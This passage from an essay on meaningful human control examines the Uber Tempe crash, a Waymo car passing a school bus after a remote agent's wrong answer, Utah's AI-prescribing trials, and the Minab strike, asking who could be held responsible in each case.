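| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
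| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; the software registered an emergency |

Two design choices explain most of this. The software predicted movement by giving each object a likely goal, such as following its lane, but it gave no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Unless it kept classifying such a person as a pedestrian, it could not predict that they would cross. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared while she was walking across the road.

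By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The supervisor was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if this would still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

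Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With perfect sensors and Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

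The car needed to brake because a person was in danger, whether or not there was a crosswalk. Uber's software made its response depend partly on crosswalk markings, much as the wolf detector depended on snow. Testing the car on a closed track with a dummy crossing first at a crosswalk and then well away from one would probably have exposed the fault.

Uber had good reason to run such a test. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for this situation but left it out of the software's design, so a great deal depended on the operators.

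During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start a response that would have prevented the crash.

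Uber did little to check that supervision worked. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. Uber then cut this to one, which let it run more cars, and had that person also log events on a tablet. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job as well, despite lacking experience in safety management.

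Vasquez arguably met both parts of the tracing condition. She had completed at least three weeks' training and had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's policy was to dismiss operators who used a phone at the wheel. A manager who met both parts is harder to identify. Various people understood the delayed braking, the disabled backup and the move to one operator, but nothing in the record shows that anyone had assessed the three together and expected to answer for the result. Even if the tracing condition was met, the tracking condition was not, because the car and its operator together responded to a person in the road only while the operator was looking.

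The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and it did not ask whether the car was under meaningful human control.

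The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. It found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash had been bound to happen eventually with no second employee in the car.

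Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this outcome. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view and enough time, and she neglected a task she had trained for. But her fault does not reduce anyone else's, and no criminal court examined the decisions that had left her as the main safeguard.

Uber's later changes show how much those decisions mattered. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second pause, made the software allow for people crossing anywhere, and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented it. People could have controlled the car most effectively when they designed and staffed it, months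 before Vasquez looked away from the road.

### A robotaxi, a remote agent and a school bus

Waymo's robotaxis have no supervisor on board. The company classifies its system as "Level 4", meaning it does all the driving within a limited area and should stop safely by itself if something fails. People elsewhere still provide "remote assistance", which the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines as information or advice that a remote human gives to a driverless vehicle. These remote agents can also act when something has gone wrong. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

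On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus. The car sent an agent in Novi the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still extended. The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. There was no crash. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

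The children's safety and Texas law both required the car to stay where it was. It did so at first, but it relied on the agent to decide what to do next, and it followed the agent's mistaken answer when it should have kept waiting for the bus. Unlike in Tempe, where a person failed to correct the software, here the software had stopped the car and a person's mistake set it moving again.

The NTSB's preliminary account omits what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer and how many other cars the agent was advising. A better camera feed would help if the picture was blurred, and more staff would help if the agent was overloaded. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm every "no", because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" delays an empty car for a minute.

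By January, Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a car in Georgia failed to stop properly for one. The agency noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and it thought similar incidents had probably happened before. At that mileage, a fault that occurs once in a million miles would occur about twice a week.

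Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. It also refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations, and the trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that the incidents continued after the recall. Federal investigators later began investigating another incident, from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

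A software update that stops a car from moving off by itself doesn't protect against a person wrongly telling it that there is no bus. Waymo could more simply have kept its cars off school bus routes while children were getting on and off. Like separate lanes for automated vehicles, this would have removed the difficult situation while engineers worked on the fault. It would also have inconvenienced passengers, and Waymo might argue that they would have been less safe with human drivers. To support that argument, Waymo would need figures for school buses in particular.

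Waymo's managers probably meet the tracing condition. They knew about the violations and chose to continue the service, and the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has testified about it to the Senate. It is unclear whether the agent meets the condition. That depends largely on whether the agent understood that "No" would send the car past the bus or thought of the task as labelling a picture.

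### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Doctors' involvement decreases in three stages, which Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

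1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Department of Commerce's twelve-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and its partners sets out the state's side of the arrangement. It relaxes certain rules for Nolla but states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and its terms of use may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. The agreement also makes binding the safety protocol that Nolla proposed.

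The system should respond to what the patient wants and to anything that makes a treatment wrong for them, such as an allergy, a pregnancy or a rash that isn't acne. The short list limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

The thresholds of 100 and 500 are weak evidence of tracking. Suppose that one patient in 50 has a reason not to receive the treatment that the AI would otherwise choose. The first 100 patients will include two such people on average, and the chance that they include none is

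0.98^100 ≈ 13 per cent.

Even if the physician agreed with every prescription, the AI might have faced the difficult question only once or twice. The first stage still protects those 100 patients, whether or not it reveals much about the AI. The later stages lack that protection, so they depend more on evidence that the first stage can't supply.

In another trial, the Utah Department of Commerce has set explicit pass marks for the company Legion's AI, which renews prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes out, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99 per cent. These pass marks are a better test than counting prescriptions, because the AI can fail to meet them.

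But a system can agree with doctors without tracking their reasons. Suppose a program approved every request, when a doctor would refuse one in 100. In the first stage, it would disagree with the doctor 2.5 times on average, with four disagreements allowed, so it would pass about nine times in ten. In the second, it would disagree ten times on average, with nine allowed. It would get through both stages about 40 per cent of the time without ever having responded to a reason to refuse. Legion's AI differs from this program because it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects, for example, suicidality or pregnancy, but the pass marks alone would not reliably distinguish the two.

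Experiments on over-reliance suggest that overall agreement may also be inflated if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. Utah could get better evidence by testing the AI on several hundred invented patients in matched pairs, with one patient in each pair pregnant or allergic.

In the first stage, the physician who approves a prescription can meet both parts of the tracing condition, given enough information and time. It is less clear who meets them in later stages. The agreement places its duties on two related companies, which may be enough for a lawsuit, but the tracing condition requires a person. If the safety protocol doesn't name someone at Nolla who understands the AI and can suspend it, the state should ask for a name before the second stage begins.

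A dispute over an earlier trial raised the question of who examines such plans. In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions by AI. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board urged the state to suspend the trial and that the AI office declined. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that Doctronic had to demonstrate safety in the first phase before it could start the second, and that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting future trials. A test of tracking needs a list of the situations in which an AI ought to refuse, and physicians on such a board are well placed to write one.

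### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the hardest case to assess. Newsweek's November article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Palantir's Maven targeting system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports, citing American officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so these explanations remain allegations.

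Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an Anthropic AI model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

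A school full of children is indisputably not a lawful target, and any process that selects targets must respond to that reason. It is much less certain what went wrong, and the three alleged causes are different failures.

If the intelligence was out of date, the process may have applied the right rule to old facts, as the hospital robot did when it relied on the order it had loaded. Investigators could check when anyone last examined images of the building. If staff ignored warnings, the institution had the necessary information but did not act on it, and the messages should show who received them. If people relied too much on AI, the records should show how often they rejected its proposals and what else they consulted. Only the third allegation is mainly about AI. An army without such software could make the first two mistakes, although software that speeds up targeting may give people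 less opportunity to notice them.

The pace is concerning but doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. If each needed half an hour of one analyst's time, the checks would take 500 hours and require about 21 analysts on duty at any time, which a large army could provide. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war, in which case the age of the information would matter more than the speed of the strikes.

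Even if a human makes the final decision, as Amodei states, the strike may not have been under meaningful human control. Like Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, whoever released the weapon may have known only what others had already approved. An assessment should therefore focus on those who put the building on a list, those who last confirmed that it was a military target, and the commander who accepted their work. An army's chain of command should make these people easy to identify from inside, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them understood Maven's limits.

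It is therefore too early to say that tracing failed or that the strike left a culpability gap, but there is already a gap in public accountability. Almost nine months after the war began, the families and the public had no official explanation, and the head of a company whose model Maven reportedly used could not say whether the model had played a part. The Pentagon could close much of that gap by publishing its findings, even if it has to withhold some details about its sources.

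### Where the same failures recur

| | Tempe | Austin | Utah acne trial | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to track | A person is crossing | Children are boarding a bus | The treatment is wrong for this patient | The building is a school |
| Did the system track it? | No | Only until the agent's wrong answer | Not yet shown | A strike hit the school; the cause is not established |
| Who met both parts of tracing? | Arguably the operator; no manager clearly did | Probably managers; unclear for the agent | Physicians in the first stage; unclear later | Not publicly known |
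| Main opportunity for control | Design and staffing | Limits on the service; the agent's answer | Approval at first, then the short list and sampling | Preparing and approving targets |
| What the institution left undone | Test for people crossing anywhere; check its operators | Keep cars away from buses until the fault was fixed | Publish evidence from difficult cases | Publish its findings |
| Evidence | Completed federal investigation | Preliminary federal findings | Contract and launch coverage | Press reports and company statements |

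In both road cases, a company knew of a weakness and left a person to make up for it. Uber relied on a lone operator to handle jaywalkers, and Waymo let a car's next move depend on one agent's reply. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule requires that a person's ability match what depends on them, and neither arrangement ensured this. Vasquez could see the road, but Uber had no effective way to make sure she looked at it. The agent in Michigan may not have had an adequate view of the bus.

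Large totals can also hide poor performance in rare cases, as the hospital robot's accuracy score did. Uber's cars had covered the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and Utah counts patients. A count of targets struck is even less informative because it doesn't show whether they were the right targets.

Outsiders had little power to demand better evidence. Arizona had no process for approving tests like Uber's on safety grounds, so nobody there had to ask how the software would handle jaywalkers. Waymo could turn down the request from Texas, and Utah's medical board could only advise. In the Minab case, the Pentagon holds most of the evidence about its own conduct and decides when to release it.
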